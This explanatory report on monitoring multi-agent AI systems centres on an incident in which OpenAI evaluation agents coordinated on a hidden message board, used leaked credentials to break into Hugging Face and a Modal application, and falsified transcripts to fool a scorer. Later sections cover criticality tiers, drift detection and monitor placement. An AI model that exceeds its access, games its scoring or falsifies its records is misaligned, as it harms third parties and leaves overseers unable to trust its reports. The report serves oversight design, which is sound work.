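OpenAI didn't pay for the investigation, but it could remove confidential information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they marked a removal. They also acknowledge that, while drafting and negotiating the text, they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their findings.

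The incident began with tasks that the agents couldn't solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer reached by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

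### Where OpenAI was looking

OpenAI already used models to monitor its agents' reasoning and actions. It focused this monitoring on internal deployments, where employees use its models for real work, and on frontier reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI says it prioritised these because they can combine its most capable models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. The monitors covered many frontier training runs and a large majority of employees' use of coding agents, but they didn't run on the evaluations in the incident.

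On 20 July, the day it connected its agents to the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), an account of how it was strengthening this monitoring. It describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, then restored some of it after adding a monitor that examined whole trajectories. This addressed a real problem, but in work that was already near the top of OpenAI's ranking.

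A ranking based on approved access would put the evaluation agents lower, because they officially had no internet connection and no route to sensitive systems. But that depended on their isolation holding, and the agents had strong hacking skills and tasks that gave them a reason to test it.

The agents also ran without OpenAI's production instructions and without its "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI had removed several safeguards from these agents without adding monitoring to compensate.

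But more coverage might not have been enough. People at OpenAI had noticed something wrong three times before the first breach of Hugging Face, about 46, 14 and 6 days earlier. On the second occasion, 27 June, they identified the message board and the run responsible for it. The failure that day was in deciding what to do with the alert, and a better detector would not have changed that. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

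### OpenAI's claim about its new monitors

OpenAI has since tested its monitors on records from the incident. It claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The agents' own words make this believable. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent preparing to use a leaked Hugging Face credential reasoned that "This is arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A monitor would have needed little inference to recognise the problem. OpenAI's technical report also describes preliminary experiments in which the auto-review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

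The claim is still weak evidence of how the monitors would perform in future. OpenAI acknowledges that during its investigation it improved its monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A replay can confirm that the monitor recognises this incident, but detecting a new kind of misbehaviour would be much harder.

OpenAI also gives no false positive rate for the replay. False alarms are a particular problem in ExploitGym, where an agent that follows the rules is also trying to hack something. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of those that behaved properly, it would have raised nearly 200 false alarms. OpenAI found that its production filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, but those filters look for hacking, so they would probably have flagged honest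 attempts at the test too.

An alert "more than a day" before the Hugging Face breach might also have come too late for Modal's customer. The agents broke into the application on Modal about 44 hours before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, so an alert 30 hours before the Hugging Face breach would fit OpenAI's claim but would have come after the Modal break-in. An alert also prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, and the responders on 27 June did not. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the work when they can't quickly rule out a real problem, which should make a repeat of that decision less likely.

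Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the claim. The METR and Redwood investigation did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and the investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

OpenAI's search of older records suggests that a monitoring programme could also have missed the problem by tracking only the overall rate of unauthorised communication. During one of the training runs that contributed to the internal research model, that rate stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data with one another, rose sharply.

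### When the records are false

All of these tests rely on the agents' transcripts, and some of the transcripts were inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts they evaluated (roughly 7%), so the record sometimes differed from what the agent had done. At least 20% of the agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

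The falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The investigators saw no agent use false records to hide a larger operation, although they couldn't rule out subtler attempts. Wherever agents explained their motive, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

OpenAI's technical report gives a more reassuring account, stating that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This could be consistent with the outside findings if the monitors read a better-protected copy than the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, but the accounts conflict if both groups read the same records. Neither account establishes which records the monitors read.

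False records are most dangerous for a monitor that reads only actions, such as the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, which never sees the agent's prose. If an agent could make a harmful call appear harmless in the record, such a monitor would have no other evidence to judge it by. Checking an action before it runs is safer than reviewing it later, provided the system then runs exactly the command that the monitor approved.

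Reading the agents' reasoning would have helped here, because the agents discussed their tampering openly in it and showed no interest in falsifying the reasoning itself. One agent supposed that its thoughts might not be recorded. This openness could disappear if future agents learn that monitors read their reasoning.

A stronger safeguard is a second record that the agent can't alter, such as a network log from a separate machine. For sensitive work, the highest automated layer of OpenAI's new system compares the transcript with such records. But it only checks runs that the lower layers have flagged, and a reviewer misled by a false transcript might not flag the run. Comparing randomly chosen transcripts with outside logs would find some of these cases even if nothing in the transcript looked suspicious.

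Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied were also missing a small amount of activity, and some seem to have ended early. They estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. A monitor should return "unknown" for the missing activity, as the joint monitor in the surveillance simulation did.

### What each approach can claim

People who favour ranking agents by criticality can argue that OpenAI ranked badly. It gave low priority to highly capable models with weakened safeguards whose task was to break into software. A ranking that accounted for those facts and didn't assume the isolation would hold could have put the evaluations at the top.

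The allocation also broke the rule that no tier should go unchecked. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents had posted on the main board within three hours of its first message, about two days before the breach. If OpenAI had monitored a random 5% of all runs as they happened, the sample would have had a 93% chance of including at least one of those 53 agents. A 1% sample would have had a 41% chance. The monitor would still have had to recognise what it was reading, but the agents made that fairly easy.

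Ranking individual agents would have been harder than ranking the evaluations. One agent joined the board about ten hours after it started and became its main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to it. OpenAI hadn't appointed it as an orchestrator, but it had an unusually large budget for its task, which could have been a reason to watch it more closely.

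The incident more strongly supports monitoring every agent. Many of the individual trajectories contained acts that wouldn't occur in a harmless run, such as using a stranger's credentials or running code on another company's servers, so the incident wasn't a team-level violation in the strict sense. The board's messages also entered the record of every agent that read them, so a monitor assigned to one agent could have learned about the others.

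Agents that refused to join the attack could have revealed it. One wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking" and that it should not take part. A monitor that looks only for agents doing harm might miss such refusals.

A cheap per-agent monitor would probably have struggled with other parts of the incident. The note of 12 May was a request for a missing file, which a monitor could easily classify as harmless. Later, some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to test ideas for the group. A monitor that saw only such an agent's actions might mistake them for a crash. Wijk and colleagues found that messages and passages of reasoning were often hard to understand without a lot of context, which cheap monitors tend not to get.

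A reviewer can tell from a single transcript that an agent is talking to others, but has to combine the records to see that 1,200 agents are dividing up work, reusing one another's discoveries and following common coordinators. The investigators think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. An overseer who saw only one suspicious run might stop it and leave the rest of the group intact.

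Detecting the group may not have required reading everything. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from tools that watched OpenAI's computer systems. Agents use a package server mainly to download software, so counting how many were writing to it might have exposed the board within hours. Agents posted 1,188 messages on the main board in the first three hours. But the responders who found the earlier board on 27 June had this kind of evidence and still let the run continue, so a joint view is useful only if the person looking at it understands what it means.

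Reading the joint record thoroughly is expensive. Wijk and colleagues used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits in six days, or about $300 per transcript. A live monitor could cost much less, because the investigators were answering many questions and often repeated their analyses. There was so much text that they had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and they made errors that the investigators missed for some time. The investigators found no case of deliberate deception, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed one.

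OpenAI would probably have stopped the attack with ordinary per-agent monitoring of the evaluations and a strict rule about acting on alerts. It would then have learned from the joint record how many other runs to stop. This conclusion depends on how openly these agents reasoned. A joint monitor would be more important if agents kept their plans out of their transcripts.

### The rules that followed

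OpenAI responded by making monitoring compulsory for large categories of work. The basic rule, which it described in August, covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra, its next flagship model, might have critical hacking abilities. It then added a broader requirement for Astra, and said it was monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

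| Period | Models | Work that OpenAI monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | Frontier models | Most internal coding use and many training runs, but not the evaluations in the incident |
| By August 2026 | At least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | All reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools |
| From August 2026 | Astra | All work that involves tools |
| November 2026 | Frontier models | Most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools |

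The August rules would have covered both models in the incident. They still rank work by criticality, but everything above a fixed capability threshold is now monitored. Their weakness is that OpenAI set the threshold at the level of a model that had already taken part in an attack, and nobody has established that slightly weaker models are safe to leave unmonitored in large groups.

The November entry comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which concludes that OpenAI should not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now believes frontier training should take place without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These tests check directly for the behaviour that began with the note of 12 May, without waiting for a real incident.

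In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI also argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration because new abilities emerge in each generation of models, which makes the argument harder to build than in aviation or nuclear power.

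Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language news report, that the documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The company would store agents' records in a form that nobody can alter, which addresses the falsified transcripts. A colleague who did not help write the case would write a "dissent report" looking for flaws in the argument. Senior leaders would then review the case, and each could veto the run.

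Two of the proposed rules deal with warnings. Under the first, training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. That would not have helped on 27 June, when staff responded to the alert and decided to let the run continue. The second rule might have helped, because it requires the company to start a plan for pausing every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. An unauthorised message board between supposedly isolated agents would clearly qualify, as long as the person who found it knew what the safety case assumed.

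According to Bu, OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice in late September. By November it reported having introduced safety cases. But the reviewers with vetoes all work for OpenAI, and the dissent report also comes from inside the company. Outside readers would get the findings of an investigation into a serious incident only after it was over.

OpenAI has since called for rules that would also bind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from 1 December, reports that labs would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models reached an agreed level of capability. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it has not proposed where to set the threshold or what a lab must do to pass.

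## Whether an agent's criticality can be judged in advance

The evaluation agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to have very little access. Someone who favours tiers would call a low criticality rating for them a scoring mistake, because a careful assessor would not have trusted the isolation. Critics of tiers think assessors will keep making such mistakes, because harm depends on what agents find, combine and pass on after they start work.

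*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure. Healthcare is critical, code deployment is high, scheduling is moderate, and information retrieval is low because people can easily verify the results. In the team that fixes the login bug, the orchestrator would be high and the summarising agent low. But nobody verifies the summarising agent's digest before the coding agent uses it, and Syed and colleagues themselves write that interacting agents behave in ways that can't be predicted from their individual properties.

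In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) go further, arguing that a team's failures can't be reduced to failures of its individual agents, so an overseer has to govern the system as a whole. Yet they also recommend ranking actions by risk, with automated rules for reversible actions and human review for irreversible ones. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to give an agent a fixed rank before it starts, and less about whether to rank at all.

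### Four ways a tier becomes wrong

A shared service can give a minor agent wide reach. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name in the shared file system, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The only harm was wasted time, but few assessors would consider permission to create a file dangerous.

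The shared service may also be the platform that companies build their agents on. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*). If a template on such a platform grants too much access, every agent built from it has the same fault. An assessor who examines the agents one by one could rate each as minor and miss the combined risk.

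Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that builds a transaction from it and a third that submits the transaction. On their scale of twelve kinds of action, retrieving data has no side effects and drafting is fully reversible, so the first two agents look safe. But together the three can complete an action that none could complete alone. In the staff survey example, neither agent had a dangerous permission, but together they identified the accountant.

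A critical agent can also delegate its permissions to an uncritical one. If the orchestrator gives the coding agent its deployment login along with a task, the coding agent can release code to customers, although it was assigned its tier on the assumption that it couldn't. An agent that lacks a permission can instead persuade one that has it to act on its behalf, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this because they tend to trust the instructions they receive. Some agents can create new agents during a run, and nobody has assessed those.

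Finally, an agent's behaviour or tools may change after the company has classified it, for example when its model's supplier releases an update or an engineer adds a tool. The classification may also become outdated because people start supervising the agent less carefully. Hsu and colleagues distinguish agents that need a person's approval for every important action from agents that ask for help only when they are unsure. If the approval log shows that people accept everything without reading it, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as the second, more autonomous kind, regardless of its settings.

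### How large an error reverses the ranking

In the worked example, the company did not monitor the summarising agent because it estimated the agent's expected harm at 0.01. Suppose the true figure is 1, the same as the orchestrator's, because the other agents act on any recommendation in its digest. The company keeps its original budgets of 1.69, 0.31 and 0.

| Agent | True expected harm | Harm left, ranked budgets | Harm left, equal budgets |
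|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 1 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Coding agent | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Summarising agent | 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Total | 2.25 | 1.37 | 1.16 |

Ranking the agents now gives a worse result than treating them all alike. With correct estimates, the company would have split its budget evenly between the orchestrator and the summarising agent, which would have left 0.99.

Let w be the summarising agent's true expected harm. The ranked plan leaves a total expected harm of 0.368 + w, and equal budgets leave 0.513 × (1.25 + w). Equal budgets leave less harm when w is above about 0.56, which is 56 times the company's estimate.

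Misjudging the chance of misbehaviour is unlikely to produce an error that large by itself. If the 0.01 stands for a 2% chance of a harm of 0.5, even certain misbehaviour would raise it only to 0.5, so the company would also have to underestimate the damage. Underestimating the chance and the damage each by a factor of 7.5 would be enough. The company could easily underestimate the damage by that much if it overlooked what the agent can reach through a shared service or a delegated login.

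Smaller errors can still make the budget wasteful, but the company can allow for them without waiting for proof. Because the formula adds up expected harm, the right weight for an agent is the average of its possible values, taking account of how likely each is. This average may be far above the most likely value. If the company thinks there is an 18% chance that the summarising agent's true figure is 1, the average is about 0.19, which is just enough to give the agent a small share of the budget.

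The ranked plan is less affected by errors about agents it already monitors. If the company had underestimated the coding agent's criticality by a factor of four and judged the others correctly, the ranked plan would leave 0.93 and equal budgets would leave 1.03.

### A score that follows the links between agents

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a way for financial companies to keep tiers and also track how agents affect one another. They score each agent on three things:

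- Impact, from 1 to 10, is the most harm a wrong or manipulated output could do. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10.
- Autonomy, from 1 to 5, runs from human approval of every action to no human review of individual actions.
- Tool complexity adds up points for the agent's tools, from 0.5 for one that reads internal data to 5 for one that takes irreversible actions, with a cap of 20.

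The risk score is then

0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool complexity.

The maximum score is 38. Agents scoring at least 28.5 go in the top tier, those scoring at least 15.2 in the middle tier, and the rest in the lowest. An agent that coordinates trades scores 35.2. An agent that indexes documents with sixty read-only tools scores 9.2, whereas a simple sum without the cap would have placed it near the top.

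The cap stops harmless tools from inflating a score, but it also limits the effect of dangerous ones. Tools can add at most 8 points, too few to lift an agent out of the lowest tier. An agent with four tools for wiring money would reach the cap, and if its other scores matched the indexer's, it would also get 9.2. The method relies on someone noticing the danger and raising the impact score.

The score also depends heavily on human approval. An agent with an impact of 9 and the maximum for tools scores 13.4 if a person approves every action, and 35 if nobody reviews its actions. With approval, the agent would start in the lowest tier, but it would belong in the highest if approval became a formality.

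Narayanan and Nagaraj then draw a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. If an agent fails a behavioural test, the system blocks all agents downstream of it, however many steps away they are. Each blocked agent gets a severity score, equal to its own risk score plus 15 for every failed agent upstream and 5 for every blocked one. Staff can use this score to see how deeply an agent is involved, but the system doesn't use it to decide whether to block the agent.

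This deals with part of the critics' objection, since one agent's failure affects how the company treats others, but the tier itself doesn't change. An agent also doesn't get a higher tier because important agents depend on it. If an agent that looks up reference data supplied the trading agent, its tier would still depend on its own scores, and it would probably face only the lowest tier's basic check on its outputs. The system could protect the trading agent from faulty data only if that check caught the fault.

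The graph also depends on the connections that engineers declare in configuration files, so it would not have included the message board that OpenAI's agents created. A shared file store can instead create too many connections. If every agent reads what every other agent writes, each one is downstream of all the rest, and a single failure stops the whole team. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle loops by treating an agent as a separate copy in each round of work, which makes the graph usable but doesn't limit how far a failure spreads through later rounds.

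The system detects changes in the agent's behaviour by comparing the average embedding of its written reasoning in approved runs with the average for its latest 100 runs. A moderate difference leads to human review. The agent goes offline if the difference is more than 1.5 times the alarm threshold, or if staff leave a moderate difference unresolved for too long.

Engineers can easily set that threshold too low. The top tier's baseline uses 500 runs, and if engineers estimate normal variation by comparing two halves of those runs, they underestimate how much an average of only 100 runs will vary. In the simulation, this mistake led to false flags for roughly 90% of top-tier agents that hadn't changed. Resampling groups of 500 and 100 runs corrected the estimate.

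One disastrous run among 100 would barely move the average, so this method is better at detecting gradual change than a single attack. Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that an attacker who knew the baseline might stay close to it.

The system has not been shown to work on real agents. It was tested in a simulation of 17 invented agents, with artificial numbers in place of reasoning and no language model. When the trading agent was made to fail, the system blocked the six agents downstream of it and left the other ten running. When a large change was added to the reasoning data of those seven agents, the drift monitor flagged all seven and none of the others. These results confirm that the calculations behave as designed, but not that the scores predict harm. The simulation also leaves out the critics' main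 case, in which an agent in the lowest tier supplies another agent.

### Repairing the tiers

One remedy is for delegated work to inherit the higher tier. Liu and colleagues apply this rule to whole systems, so agents share a tier and can't be ranked within a team.

A narrower rule would attach the tier to the task. When the orchestrator delegates part of a release, the coding agent would get top-tier monitoring until that part was finished, then return to its usual tier. The company can also reduce what the coding agent inherits by narrowing its authority at the handoff, so that it never receives the deployment login. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this at each handoff and checking authorisation again before every privileged action.

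Criticality tiers also need to pass from the agent that acts to the agents that inform it. The summarising agent would inherit a higher tier whenever the orchestrator was about to rely on its summary. This is probably more useful than inheritance through delegation, because it covers agents that can only influence what other agents do. But in a team whose agents all read the same files, it would again put almost every agent in the top tier, unless the monitor could trace which files a decision relied on.

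Re-tiering is simplest when a recorded change triggers it. Hsu and colleagues propose giving every assessment an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it. The list includes a new kind of high-consequence action, the removal of a critical control, new routes for delegation, and a change of model that could affect the behaviour the assessors tested. They also suggest a stricter version in which assessments lapse after a set number of days unless somebody renews them. For long tasks, Reid and colleagues add that withdrawing a permission must interrupt an agent already at work, because a check at the start can't catch later changes.

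How often the company checks for changes also matters. Narayanan and Nagaraj check a top-tier agent's instructions for changes every time it runs, but a lowest-tier agent's only once a week. Checking less often saves little, because comparing two versions of a file takes almost no computation, and it leaves the longest delay for the agents whose criticality would matter most if it rose undetected.

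Some changes do not appear in a configuration file. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) proposes recalculating risk continuously from every interaction, with classifiers for sensitive data, false statements, unusual behaviour and actions outside an agent's permitted scope. A company that adopted this proposal would have to monitor every agent to learn which ones needed more monitoring, which is close to what supporters of cheap universal monitoring already recommend.

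The other remedies therefore require a minimum level of monitoring for every agent, which is also a remedy itself. The table shows how much this minimum hurts in the worked example if the company's estimate for the summarising agent is right, and how much it helps if the true figure is 1.

| Budget plan | Harm left if the estimate of 0.01 is right | Harm left if the true figure is 1 |
|---|---|---|
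| Ranked, no minimum | 0.38 | 1.37 |
| Ranked, minimum of 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.29 |
| Ranked, minimum of 0.3 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Equal budgets | 0.65 | 1.16 |

A minimum of 0.3 protects against this error almost as well as equal budgets do, and it loses far less than they do if the estimate was right. A minimum of 0.1 gives much less direct protection. It is useful mainly because it may help the company discover its mistake in time to change the budgets.

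The people who choose the scores may also benefit from low ones, another weakness that independent review addresses. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, the head of the business line sets the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. A single point can change an agent's tier. Their capital-reporting agent has an impact of 10 and a risk score of 29.0, just inside the top tier. An impact of 9 would lower the risk score to 26.6 and put the agent in the middle tier, which requires fewer sample runs for the behavioural baseline.

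A countersignature helps only if the second person has evidence of their own. Hsu and colleagues separate three levels of evidence: what a company reports about its agent, what it has tested itself, and what a qualified outside assessor has tested. They grade the agent's autonomy, setting, permitted actions and controls separately, and the weakest grade becomes the overall grade. An untested claim about human approval therefore lowers the overall grade even if the agent's permissions were tested thoroughly. Even the basic level would reveal some errors, such as a policy that describes an agent as read-only when its login lets it write.

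Outside testing is expensive, so Hsu and colleagues recommend it mainly for higher-risk agents. A company that follows this advice will have the least evidence about the agents it has rated lowest, including any it should have rated higher. It could send a few randomly chosen low-tier agents for the full assessment to see how often their tiers change.

### Testing whether tiers predict harm

There is little evidence that tiers predict harm. Liu and colleagues' scores describe typical agents, not particular deployments, and Syed and colleagues state that the severity ratings in their survey are their own judgements. A simple first test would be for several assessors to score the same agents separately. If they often disagreed about the tier, it could hardly predict harm reliably.

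A company's ordinary incident records would not show whether criticality can be judged in advance, because closer monitoring detects more misbehaviour. Suppose agents in the top and bottom tiers misbehave equally often, but the company detects 82% of misbehaviour in the top tier and 10% in the bottom one. Its records would show about eight times as many incidents in the top tier, so the tiers would appear to predict misbehaviour.

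A fair test would fix the tiers in advance, choose runs at random from every tier and examine them all with the same strong monitor. The company would compare the frequency and severity of harm across tiers. In the worked example, the ranked plan loses its advantage once the unmonitored agent accounts for about 31% of the team's potential harm, so the most useful figure is the bottom tier's share of that harm. Measuring it would take many runs, because even if the company examined 3,000 random low-tier runs and found no harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000.

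Investigators would also have to record every agent that contributed to an incident, not only the one that took the last step. If the summarising agent passes on a hostile instruction and the orchestrator releases the result, counting the incident only against the orchestrator would make the original tiers look right. Reid and colleagues warn that some harms have no single decisive step, so the record may need to name several agents.

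Companies can measure reach before an incident occurs. Reid and colleagues recommend planting faults in a test copy of the whole system, at points such as handoffs and shared memory, to see whether the team contains, amplifies or recovers from them. They cite Barrak's study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure and later agents corrected few of the errors they received. In the login team, an engineer could plant a false recommendation in the summarising agent's digest and count how often it reached the code that the orchestrator released. If it often did, the engineer would know before deployment that the agent's estimate of 0.01 was too low.

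## Where to place a limited number of monitors

Planting faults can also help a company decide where to put its monitors, because it shows which agents' mistakes reach the final product. Placing monitors based on these results follows the consequence principle, which is to put them where a mistake or an attack would do the most harm. The information principle is to put them where one record reveals the most about the rest of the team.

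### A team where the two principles disagree

Suppose the company expands its login team to six agents. The orchestrator still divides the work, but a separate release agent now holds the deployment rights. An email agent reads customers' messages for the summarising agent, and a testing agent tries out the coding agent's drafts. The table shows how many handoffs (messages that pass on work or instructions) each pair exchanges in a typical run.

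| Pair of agents | Handoffs |
|---|---|
| Orchestrator and coding agent | 4 |
| Orchestrator and summarising agent | 4 |
| Orchestrator and release agent | 1 |
| Coding agent and testing agent | 4 |
| Summarising agent and email agent | 4 |

A monitor that reads one agent's record covers every handoff that agent sends or receives. If the company can run only one monitor, it would go on the release agent under the consequence principle, because no other agent can break the service for customers. Under the information principle, it would go on the orchestrator, whose record contains nine of the 17 handoffs, compared with only one in the release agent's record.

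A monitor on the release agent could block a bad release but might not recognise one, because the instruction to release looks the same whether or not a hostile email influenced the code. A monitor on the orchestrator would have more information about how the code was written, but it wouldn't see what the release agent did after receiving its instruction.

### Where mistakes do the most damage

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured consequence by planting faults in more than 100 workflows whose steps pass their outputs to later steps. They changed a step's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output with a faulty one. They then reran the later steps and measured the drop in the final answer's accuracy.

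Faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step did the next most, since a misread instruction can cause errors in every later step. Faults in the middle did the least. A step was more vulnerable if it combined more inputs, but the number of steps that received its output made little difference. Ro and colleagues therefore check the last step first, then the first step, then the middle steps with the most inputs. In the six-agent team, they would check the release agent first.

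The system raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checking. It also chooses which kind of check to use at each step, so the gain can't all be attributed to placement.

*BRA-Audit* tests placement more directly by comparing its scheduler, which favours influential and long-unaudited agents, with random placement. The researchers told 20% of the agents to introduce errors, then audited 40% of the eligible outputs.

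| Audits | Accuracy on 150 logic questions | Score on a research task |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no audits | 92% | 0.90 |
| Attack, no audits | 39% | 0.38 |
| Attack, 40% audited at random | 82% | 0.82 |
| Attack, 40% chosen by *BRA-Audit* | 86% | 0.90 |
| Attack, all audited | 89% | 0.90 |

Random audits achieved about 90% of the scheduler's improvement on the logic questions and 85% on the research task. One likely reason is that each audit covers all the work since the previous audit, so even a badly placed one examines several agents. Careful placement still helped, but a company worried about deliberate evasion might give up four percentage points to keep its audits unpredictable.

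Auditing everything also caused more false alarms. On logic questions with no attack, the auditors wrongly flagged 12% of runs when they checked every output and 4.7% when they checked 40% of them.

### How AgentSoV chooses what to measure

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, apply the information principle. They adapt a manufacturing method called Stream of Variation, which models how an error at one station on a production line affects measurements at later stations. AgentSoV does the same for a team of agents in four steps:

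1. It groups the team's record into stages. If a search agent finds facts, a coding agent analyses them and the orchestrator answers, the stages could be retrieval, reasoning and final response.
2. It turns each stage's output into a few numbers, called a virtual measurement. These might count failed tool calls or represent the meaning of a text.
3. It learns from fault-free runs how each stage normally depends on its input and on earlier stages.
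4. When a run fails, it compares the measurements with their predicted values and looks for the stage where a fault would best explain all the differences.

In the simplest case, where each stage depends on the one before, the model is

xₖ = Fxₖ₋₁ + Buₖ + Hzₖ + noise

yₖ = Cxₖ + noise.

Here xₖ is a list of numbers describing the state of the work at stage k, uₖ is the stage's input, zₖ is any fault that starts there, and yₖ is the virtual measurement. The matrix F determines how much of the previous state carries over. B and H determine how inputs and faults affect the state, and C determines which parts of the state the measurement shows.

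In the paper's illustration, the state has one number each for retrieval, reasoning and verification. A retrieval fault of size 1 changes the first stage's state by (1, 0.3, 0.2). Multiplying this change by F gives the change at the second stage, (0.9, 0.45, 0.32). A reasoning fault that starts at the second stage changes that stage's state by (0, 1, 0) and leaves the first stage normal. The two patterns differ clearly, but an overseer who saw only the final answer might not be able to tell which fault had occurred.

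To decide which stages to measure, AgentSoV looks for the set S of at most b stages that maximises

log det(Σ Iₗ + ηI), summed over the stages l in S.

The matrix Iₗ describes how much stage l's measurement reveals about each possible fault, compared with normal variation. I is the identity matrix, and η is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant (det) tends to be larger when the measurements reveal different faults than when they repeat each other.

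Suppose two faults are possible and the company can measure two stages. Stages A and B each provide 4 units of information about the first fault and none about the second. Stage C provides 2 units about the second fault only. With η set to 1 for easy arithmetic, A and B give a determinant of 9 × 1 = 9, while A and C give 5 × 3 = 15. The method therefore chooses C over B, although B provides more information by itself.

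Zhang and colleagues tested partial observation on two sets of runs. On runs by Magentic-One, Microsoft's team of agents, measuring 10% of the stages located faults as accurately as measuring all of them. On runs by a single tool-using agent, measuring more stages helped. The Magentic-One set has only 54 failures, so one more correct answer changes the accuracy by almost two percentage points. Even when it measured every stage, AgentSoV identified the right step in only 39% of those failures, compared with 31.5% for the best of three ways of asking GPT-5.5.

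Extra measurements could also make diagnosis worse. In a third set of runs, with five agents, hiding the outputs of either of two agents improved diagnostic accuracy because their measurements obscured signs of faults elsewhere.

The experiments also support treating consequence and information separately. Failures didn't always begin in the stages whose inputs most affected the final output, so a company that monitored only those stages could miss the origin of some faults.

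Zhang and colleagues state that no dedicated benchmark yet tests how well different methods place a limited number of monitors in a team. They suggest their own experiments as a starting point.

AgentSoV traces faults and doesn't detect deliberate misbehaviour. Its tests start from runs that failed through errors such as a wrong tool argument or a missing call. It measures departures from normal work, so it can't tell a harmful action from one that is unusual but harmless, and an agent could do harm while the measurements stayed normal. An overseer could use its method for finding measurements that don't repeat each other, but the 10% result doesn't justify leaving the other 90% of stages unwatched.

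### Choosing monitors one at a time

A company with 50 agents and ten monitors has about 10 billion possible placements. Guestrin, Krause and Singh (2005), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, proved that finding the most informative set of sensors is NP-complete for the measure they used, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds it. The greedy method, a common shortcut, repeatedly adds the monitor that brings the largest improvement. It needs only 455 evaluations in this example.

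The greedy method works well when adding monitors brings diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Krause and Guestrin (2007), in *Near-Optimal Observation Selection Using Submodular Functions*, explain that adding a sensor helps more when few are deployed than when many are. In the six-agent team, a monitor on the coding agent covers eight handoffs if it is the only monitor. If the company already monitors the orchestrator, the coding agent's monitor adds only four handoffs, because the orchestrator's record contains the other four.

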